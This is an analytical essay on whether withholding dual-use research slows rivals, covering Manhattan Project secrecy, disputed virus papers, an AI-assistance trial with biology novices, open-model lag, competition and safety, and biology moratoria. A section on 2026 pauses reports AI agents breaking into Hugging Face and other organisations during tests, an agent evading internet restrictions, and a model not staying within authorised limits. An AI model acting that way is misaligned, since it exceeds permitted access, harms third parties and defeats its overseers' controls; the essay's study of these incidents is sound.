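| Carbon is suitable for use in a reactor, spring 1940 | Fermi withheld it | German scientists measured carbon wrongly and gave up on it |
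| Reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, May 1940 | Louis Turner of Princeton withheld it | German scientists had the same idea by July |
| Uranium can be turned into neptunium, a step towards plutonium, June 1940 | Two physicists at Berkeley published it | Soviet scientists overlooked it until 1943, when spies told them about plutonium |

### What the secrecy achieved

Weart thinks Fermi's carbon measurement mattered most. The Germans rejected carbon and tried to build a reactor with heavy water, which they never had enough of. He suggests that publishing the measurement might have changed the course of the war. Ord's account makes this less certain, since published knowledge spreads only if somebody recognises what it is for. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite, a form of carbon, in Physical Review in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed it. The Soviet physicists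 likewise overlooked the neptunium paper in the same journal.

Germany may also have been the wrong country to worry about. According to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023), its scientists did no work on a bomb or plutonium, and their reactor experiments did not attempt a self-sustaining chain reaction. If so, the correct value for carbon might have given Germany a better reactor without bringing it much closer to a weapon. The Americans could not have known this in 1940, so withholding the result was still a reasonable precaution.

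The secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist to the American project. Georgii Flerov wanted to restart Soviet nuclear research, which had stopped when Germany invaded in 1941. He noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics, concluded that the United States had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. A 1995 article in The New York Review of Books, on David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, says it is unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Stalin authorised new research that September, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*, but made it a high industrial priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

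Flerov inferred from the missing papers that a secret existed, and spies supplied much of its content. The bombing of Hiroshima then settled the largest remaining doubt by proving that a bomb could be built. Ord considers that fact one of the most important secrets, because until then a government risked spending a fortune on something impossible. Even small deletions could attract attention. The Americans removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second release of Smyth's report, and Soviet readers noticed the deletion by comparing the two versions line by line.

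The physicists probably delayed some rivals by withholding detailed measurements, though nobody can say by how long. Secrecy worked less well for ideas that any good physicist could work out from public information. The physicists also had advantages that few later scientists have had. Only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments, most American papers in the field went through one journal, and a world war had persuaded almost everyone of the danger. Their rivals were governments that already employed expert physicists, so the case cannot show whether publication would have helped someone without such experts.

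### Three disputed virus papers

Biologists have faced similar decisions since 2001, usually after finishing the research and with no war to unite them. The first dispute began when Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their Australian colleagues unexpectedly made the mousepox virus more deadly while looking for a way to control mice. After discussing whether to publish, they did so in the Journal of Virology in 2001, partly because they thought a public warning was the best protection against misuse. Critics replied that hostile readers could also learn from the warning what to try with smallpox, a related virus that infects people.

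The dispute helped persuade the United States to set up an advisory board on such research in 2004. Warmbrod (2023) explains in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* that the board's definition of dual-use research could cover almost any scientific work. The board therefore added a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment.

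The board's first prominent case came in 2005, when Nature and Science were about to publish the remaining genetic sequence of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and a report of its reconstruction. The board voted unanimously for publication, reasoning that the work could help scientists prepare for another pandemic. Donald Kennedy, the editor of Science, said afterwards that he would have published even if the board had voted against it, unless the government had classified the research. In a New York Times article, *Recipe for Destruction* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publication "extremely foolish". They wanted governments to keep such sequences as secret as weapon designs.

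The third dispute concerned horsepox, another relative of smallpox. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had made the virus from synthetic DNA, with funding from a company that hoped to develop a vaccine. Science rejected their paper, saying it offered too little new biology to justify the burden of a dual-use review. Nature Communications also rejected it. PLOS ONE's own dual-use committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published the paper in January 2018. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, and newspapers had reported it in 2017, so the paper could add only the details. Critics said the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans replied that scientists had long known this was possible.

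Three groups of people made these decisions, and all the papers were published. The horsepox paper needed only one journal to accept it, which resembles the unilateralist's curse. Warmbrod remarks that surprisingly little research is censored, even though American biodefence spending increased greatly after 2001.

No publicly known attack has drawn on any of the three papers. This is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, since very few people attempt biological attacks and a paper remains available to anyone who tries later. It is just as hard to show that the papers prevented harm. The journals published the central finding each time, so there is no withheld finding to compare them with.

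### Written knowledge and practical skill

Studies of how much people can do with written instructions provide better evidence. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even governments found it hard to move biological weapons work from one place to another. The staff of a new Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, had detailed instructions from an older site, but they still needed experienced specialists from elsewhere and several years to make the process work. Much of the knowledge was tacit skill that teams had built up together and could lose when they broke up.

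Terrorists have had the same difficulty. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with ample money and some trained scientists, tried for years to make biological weapons and failed. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of how the cult developed its weapons. The cult's chemists did make sarin, a nerve gas, which the cult used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Because the cult could turn published chemistry into a weapon but failed with published biology, its history suggests that a lack of practical skill does not protect people equally well from every kind of published knowledge.

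It also protects them only from people who lack the skill. Warmbrod recalls that letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 ill in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own infectious disease institute, though he died before any trial. Someone with that training might need only one new finding, which would put them in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

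### A trial with novices

AI might weaken this barrier by answering questions and correcting mistakes, as an experienced colleague would. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that modelled how a laboratory would produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructions or list of which supplies to use. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers turned off.

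The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

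Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.3 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of the internet group completed all three, this would mean about 9% with AI, though anything from 5% to 15% would fit the data. AI seems to have helped most with getting started and making partial progress, since for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than the internet group reached the step.

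The participants' experience helps explain why the models did not help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The models often gave wrong answers on the task requiring detailed work with DNA sequences, and a beginner may not notice such errors. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

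The trial was too small to detect an effect of AI reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials and letting people do the tasks separately, so the results do not show that anyone could complete a whole project. On the other hand, a determined attacker might work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and learn to use AI better than the participants did after four hours of training.

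The most serious limit is the age of the models. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers have since released several more capable generations. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Research in this field tends to be out of date by the time officials read it. At a 2025 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant said that the studies shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

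The internet group's results are also evidence about publication, since its members could read almost anything that scientists had made public. More than nine in ten still failed to complete the core tasks, which supports the view that papers are not enough. But more than half learned to grow cells without a teacher, although experts had expected that task to depend heavily on tacit skill. The need for tacit skill is still a barrier, but for some techniques it is a lower one than people who rely on it have assumed.

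### How fast open AI models follow closed ones

Most of the skill is built into an AI model itself, so the spread of a capability depends mainly on how soon it appears in a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that measures progress in AI, reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months.

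Other estimates differ somewhat. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on tests with private questions as on public tests. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. If the same ratio applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months.

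When progress is fast, open models can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

Open developers can catch up by using published research, discovering methods independently, hiring people from competitors, or copying a closed model by training on its answers. The first reasoning models show how hard it is to tell these routes apart. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, but did not publish how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar scores on many tests. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from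 OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek described a training method of its own. The release of o1 had also shown that the approach worked, which was useful to know even without a paper. Hiroshima had likewise shown the Soviet Union that an atomic bomb worked.

DeepSeek then published its method and weights, and within weeks university researchers had reproduced parts of the method in small models. OpenAI's secrecy had kept DeepSeek no more than a few months behind, but DeepSeek's openness gave the capability to many more people. This suggests that withholding papers does little to stop well-funded rivals, but that withholding weights could substantially limit who can use a capability, provided that followers as well as leaders withhold them.

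A lag of four to seven months offers more protection against AI that finds software flaws than against AI that helps design a pathogen. A few months is usually long enough to patch a software flaw, but vaccine makers would need longer. Even the fast response to the coronavirus took almost 11 months from the publication of the genome to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine.

### How the remedies fared

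OpenAI gained some time by releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019: a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained from OpenAI's published description with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then anyone could have used the Brown copy for three months, so the company had probably overestimated the danger of the model. The delay did let outside researchers study how convincing the model's text was and how to detect it, and it did fairly little harm to everyone else.

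Evo 2's developers took a more lasting precaution by leaving certain viruses out of the DNA model's training data. In their tests, the model predicted the properties of human viruses poorly, as they had intended. Other researchers later found that further training could restore some of this ability. The exclusion therefore works better against casual users than against people with the data and skill to retrain the model. It also makes Evo 2 less useful to scientists who study human viruses to develop treatments.

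In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that the software DNA manufacturers use to screen orders could miss dangerous proteins designed with AI. Before publishing, they confidentially warned the software's makers and worked with them, and several improved their products. *Science* then published the findings without the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds that material and vets people who ask for it, with stricter conditions for the more dangerous parts.

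This is the most promising of the three remedies, because defenders received the information first and other scientists can still check the work. It suited the problem unusually well because the researchers knew which companies needed the warning, and those companies could update their software within months. Evans and his colleagues could not have done the same for horsepox, since no software update would protect people from a recreated smallpox virus. Managed access also depends on the withheld details being hard to work out.

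### Evidence that would change minds

A larger trial with current models would be the most useful test of the biological argument. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial should also include trained biologists, because a new method or an AI model may help them more than it helps beginners. If AI made little difference to either group, the case for restricting general scientific knowledge, or the models that explain it, would be much weaker. That result would not settle what to do about a specific finding that experts don't already know.

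Defenders of openness would have to reconsider if the trial showed that AI doubled or tripled success, especially if open models did as well as closed ones. They should also change their minds about a particular kind of release if investigators traced a serious attack to it and showed that the attackers could not have carried it out with what was already available. Many of them already accept this test of marginal risk, though evidence of this kind would come only after an attack.

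When open AI developers keep their best models closed, as Alibaba has begun to do, the results could inform both sides. Withholding weights would look futile if comparable capabilities still reached the public within a few months through leaks, theft or new competitors. If the lag grew to two or three years, supporters of withholding could show that it had given defenders much more time.

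## Does competition make developers less careful?

The race models assume that competitors gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and many experts believe that AI developers behave this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who rated 24 risks in late 2025. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity. On average, the experts saw a 16.6% chance that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The survey's definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so this is not a forecast of mass deaths. The ratings are also opinions and don't show how developers behave.

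### Rushed proteins

The best measurements of rushed work come from structural biology, where mistakes seldom hurt anyone. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, usually by growing a crystal, firing X-rays through it and fitting a model to the pattern. Most journals require them to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before they publish. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to test whether the priority rule makes scientists rush. They began with 128,876 structures deposited between 1971 and 2018 and kept only the first structure of each protein, which left 20,434.

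Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's objective measures of quality into one score: how sharp the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside for checking, and how many of the model's angles are physically implausible. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure.

Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a race when two teams had both deposited the same protein before either structure became public. But scientists respond to rivals they fear, many of whom never appear in the data. So Hill and Stein also estimated each protein's potential, meaning how often other scientists would probably cite its structure. They predicted this from facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it.

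They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Races occurred for about 10% of the high-potential proteins and 6% of the low-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

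Important proteins might simply be harder to work with. But adjusting for protein size made little difference to the result, and the same lead scientist tended to do worse work on high-potential proteins than on others. As a stronger check, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and they published 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other scientists. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but much less steeply. Subtracting their decline from that of other scientists leaves a fall of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition.

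That subtraction is fair only if hidden difficulties affect both groups equally. The genomics groups have larger teams and work on smaller, less studied proteins, so they may differ in other ways too. But they may also compete for credit to some extent, which would make the true effect larger than 0.4.

More awkwardly, structures from actual races were not significantly worse than the rest, with an estimated difference of only 0.018 standard deviations. Hill and Stein blame their measure of races, which misses rivals who never deposit anything but may still make a scientist rush. This is plausible, but their main result then depends on potential being a good guide to how much competition scientists expect. That result has some independent support from a survey experiment, in which Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed to researchers in several fields. Those who thought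 it very competitive reported working faster and making fewer quality checks, though what researchers report may differ from what they do in the laboratory.

Researchers may also rush more than the stakes justify. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish. According to iSchools, an association of university information schools, they also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who greatly overestimated both their chance of losing a race and how much losing would hurt them.

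Later teams usually repaired the rushed work, but they normally needed a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, assuming $120,000 a structure. This is wasteful, but repeating an experiment could not undo the harm from an escaped pathogen. Rushed measurements also don't necessarily mean poor safety, since a hurried biologist might skip a second measurement and still follow her institution's rules for handling a virus. But she may have less reason to be careful about safety, because other scientists can see a poor structure in the archive and they seldom see a neglected safety procedure.

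### A race between paired players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies risk-taking directly, though only in an online game. It analyses the choices of 338 people, each playing a company that competed with another player's to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of ending it. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60%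 or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe would each have 59 points after nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each if the maximum risk was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. In those groups, as in the race models, both players would do better if they both chose Safe, but many still chose Unsafe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people played.

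When they looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (a logistic regression coefficient of about 0.6), which would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. But the association was weaker in the kind of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The coefficient was then 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

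The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. This association was significant in the analysis that controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not in the one that didn't (p = 0.113). Its direction also depends on what the players had just chosen. The table adds up the coefficients from the two analyses. Negative numbers mean that players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, and positive numbers mean the opposite.

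| Previous round | Without the first move | With the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development therefore fits mainly the first row, and even there it depends on the choice of analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their findings are exploratory and do not establish cause and effect. A player's position depends on both players' earlier choices, so habitual risk-takers can easily end up ahead.

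The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Some players might have chosen Unsafe just for the extra points even if they had played alone. Setbacks harmed only the player who took the risk. Developers whose accidents would harm other people might be less careful than these players, or more careful if they feared blame.

### Testing times and conditional promises

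Reports about AI companies address the question more directly but are harder to interpret. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. It linked the change to pressure to keep up with competitors. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities had been found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

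Both explanations could be true. OpenAI had few close competitors when it tested GPT-4 and several by 2025, but automated testing also improved in those years. Comparing the two dates cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of better automation. Shorter testing is also less worrying if a new model differs only slightly from one the company has already examined thoroughly.

That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may now relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and only if the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the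 other developer's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since the leader in that model can take more precautions when it is further ahead.

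These policies are good evidence that companies expect competition to limit their precautions. A company that thought safety would not put it at a disadvantage would have no reason to make its promises depend on its rivals. The policies are weaker evidence that competition has already made anyone less careful, because a company may never use such a clause. A reasonable argument for them is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the public may face almost the same danger and have less influence over it. But each company judges for itself whether a rival has been careless, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

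### Pauses after incidents

In 2026 both companies held back some of their work, even though competition was at least as intense as before. The table shows what each company stopped and what happened beforehand.

| What had happened | What the company held back |
|---|---|
| In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
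| From April, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders; some higher-risk training, for several weeks |
| On 20 September, an OpenAI agent evaded internet restrictions during training | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
| In internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | The model's planned release in October |

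OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It is less clear why OpenAI paused training in September. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the agent that evaded the restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

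The order of events suggests that incidents explain these pauses better than agreement between the companies. The August pauses came before 12 September, when Dario Amodei publicly called for a slower pace and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's. Both also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. The September calls for restraint may still have made it easier for OpenAI to stop a second time, because Anthropic could not easily mock OpenAI for slowing down after Amodei had called for a slowdown himself.

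Self-interest may explain much of the restraint. A company whose software breaks into other organisations risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. An agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. These reasons to be careful are strongest when people can see an accident and trace it to the developer. They would do much less to prevent a danger that has never caused harm.

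The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI gave up the release because of its own tests, before the public had used the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was then ahead of OpenAI's best released model on Artificial Analysis's index of AI capability, so OpenAI held back while behind on that measure, the opposite of what the laboratory study's title suggests. The case shows that competition from a close rival does not always lead a company to release a model. But a single case cannot show what companies usually do, and this one came during months of bad publicity about OpenAI's agents.

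None of this shows whether competition contributed to the incidents. More careful preparation might have prevented the badly configured tests at Anthropic, for example, but there is no public evidence that rushing caused the mistakes.

### Races against absent rivals

Governments have also hurried because of rivals who were far behind or not competing at all. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear of a German one, although Germany never came close to building a weapon.

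That fear did lead the physicists to take at least one unusual risk. In 1942 they planned to build the first nuclear reactor in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction. Arthur Compton, who ran the project, let Enrico Fermi build it under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground in the city instead. Compton did not ask the university's president, because he expected him to refuse. Fermi had calculated that he could control the reaction safely, and he was right. In peacetime Compton would probably have waited for the forest site.

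Scientists can be reckless even without a rival. In May 1946, when no other country had the bomb, the physicist Louis Slotin was demonstrating a dangerous experiment at Los Alamos, using a screwdriver to keep two pieces of metal apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died of radiation poisoning nine days later. Overconfidence explains his death better than competition does.

The "missile gap" was a similar misjudgement. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed that it was also far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Some forecasters had expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of these missiles within a few years. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead,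 but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

Haste affected the missiles themselves as well as how many were built. The US Air Force built bases for its first long-range missile, the Atlas, while it was still testing the design. In 1963 and 1964, fuelling exercises destroyed four Atlas silos. The missile's liquid fuel would have been hazardous even without the rush, so the schedule may not have caused the accidents.

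These cases suggest that a government may take the same risks against an imaginary rival as against a real one, much as structural biologists hurry because they overestimate their chance of losing a race. If so, better intelligence could sometimes make developers more careful without an agreement between rivals. But learning that a rival is less of a threat does not always slow a project, as the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos showed.

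### Why biology has not produced an arms race

Fear of a rival does not always start a race. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), reject the idea that advances in biology will push states into competing to build biological weapons. They count only about two dozen countries that have had organised programmes since 1900, with at most ten at any one time, in the late 1970s. In 2025 the US government listed two, Russia and North Korea, and had concerns about Iran and China. The number has fallen during decades of rapid progress in biology.

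Cross and Carus's main explanation is that these weapons have been of little military use. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use they know of. A contagious pathogen could spread back to the country that released it, a danger the COVID-19 pandemic made obvious. States therefore gave up little by agreeing to ban such weapons. Cross and Carus think this lack of usefulness matters more than moral disapproval, because they see no increase in programmes even though respect for the ban has weakened.

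Cross and Carus also doubt that fear of rivals explains most past programmes. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons, but American officials mainly used the poor intelligence to justify a programme that influential scientists already wanted. More recently, Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States of secret biological weapons work. If suspicion were enough to start a race, some country should have responded by starting its own programme, but they find no evidence that any did.

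Their count is less reliable than it looks. They admit that intelligence agencies can rarely detect a small biological programme, and that American agencies badly underestimated the Soviet one. The low number of known programmes could therefore partly reflect concealment. New technology might also make the weapons more useful, for example by letting an attacker limit whom they harm, which would undermine the main explanation. Still, the history of biological weapons is a clear reason not to assume that states will race to build whatever science makes possible.

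This reasoning is less reassuring about AI, because states stayed out of a biological arms race largely because they saw little to gain, while AI already has obvious commercial and military uses. The argument also concerns only weapons, so it does not show that ordinary biologists are careful. Researchers hurrying to publish a vaccine study could cause an accident even if no government wanted a biological weapon.

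### Evidence that would settle the matter

A better experiment could answer the narrow question of whether having a rival makes people take more risks. Researchers would randomly assign some players to work alone and others to face a competitor, with the same rewards for finishing quickly. A computer could play the competitor and choose its moves at random, so that they would not depend on earlier play. The researchers would also need to register the predictions about a rival's moves and about falling behind before seeing any data.

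In biology, researchers could compare accidents and near misses in laboratories racing for the same discovery with those in laboratories that have no close rival. Hill and Stein's measure of potential might help identify where competition is fiercest. Honest figures are hard to get, because a laboratory that reports every small accident can look more dangerous than one that hides them.

For AI companies, the most useful evidence would be a dated record of how long they tested each model, which tests they dropped, and when they learned of a competitor's launch. Surprise launches would be especially informative, because automation could not easily explain why a company repeatedly cut its testing just after one and restored it when its lead grew. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if testing times fell steadily whatever competitors did, and outside testers found no more missed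 dangers than before. It would also be hard to believe that competition overrides care if companies regularly stopped before anything had gone wrong, while a close competitor carried on.

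## Have biologists' own moratoria held?

Biologists have several times agreed to limit their work before anyone was hurt, so their record is a good test of whether researchers can restrain themselves. In four of the five cases below, scientists paused or renounced a kind of research. In the fifth, companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen their orders and customers.

| Case | Who agreed | What they gave up | Who could defect | What happened |
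|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading molecular biologists | A few kinds of experiment, until they had safety rules | Other laboratories, or a government in secret | Funding rules replaced the pause |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | 39 influenza researchers | Some experiments on how the virus spreads, at first for 60 days | Laboratories that had not signed | The pause lasted a year |
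| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Organisers of an international summit | Pregnancies from edited embryos, until loosely defined conditions were met | Anyone with the skill and a fertility clinic | One scientist went ahead in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | 38 scientists, then nearly 100 people | A goal that nobody can yet reach | For now, only a very well-funded project | Nobody has yet had the chance to break it |
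| DNA synthesis screening, since 2009 | Companies with most of the market | Suspicious orders, and the cost of finding them | Companies outside the agreement | Members still screen, but the checks have gaps |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University put off one of his experiments after colleagues told him it might be dangerous. In July 1974 he and ten other prominent biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

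There is no public record of anyone breaking the pause. It lasted only seven months, and several of the people who called for it had invented the techniques, so some of the people most likely to break it had signed the letter. Fear of the law also helped. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), says the meeting began to set guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability.

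In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into rules for the work it paid for. Scientists found it harder to comply when they were competing to make a discovery first. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved piece.

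Critics object that Asilomar dealt only with accidents. Its organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, partly to make agreement easier. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding a weapons programme, despite having signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The public had no part in the decisions, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered a halt to some of the work at Harvard and MIT, then wrote local rules after a panel of residents studied the question. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree on safety when they all want to continue their work, but it provides little evidence about people who intend harm.

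### Bird flu

By 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each used NIH money to make versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In December 2011 the US advisory board that had approved the 1918 influenza papers in 2005 recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the new findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

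On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments so that governments and scientists could discuss them. Fouchier and Kawaoka gave up relatively little by pausing, because they had already finished their experiments and could expect the credit.

The redaction plan failed first, because health officials and vaccine researchers would still have needed the missing details and nobody had a workable way to decide who should receive them. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay. In March the US board reviewed revised papers and reversed its position, backing publication of Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of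 June. By contrast, when Wittmann and colleagues withheld data in 2025, they had an organisation ready to vet applicants.

The researchers' pause lasted longer than planned because governments were slow to set conditions for resuming. In January 2013 the researchers ended it for countries that had set them. Researchers with American funding waited for new US rules, which came the next month. No signatory is known to have resumed early.

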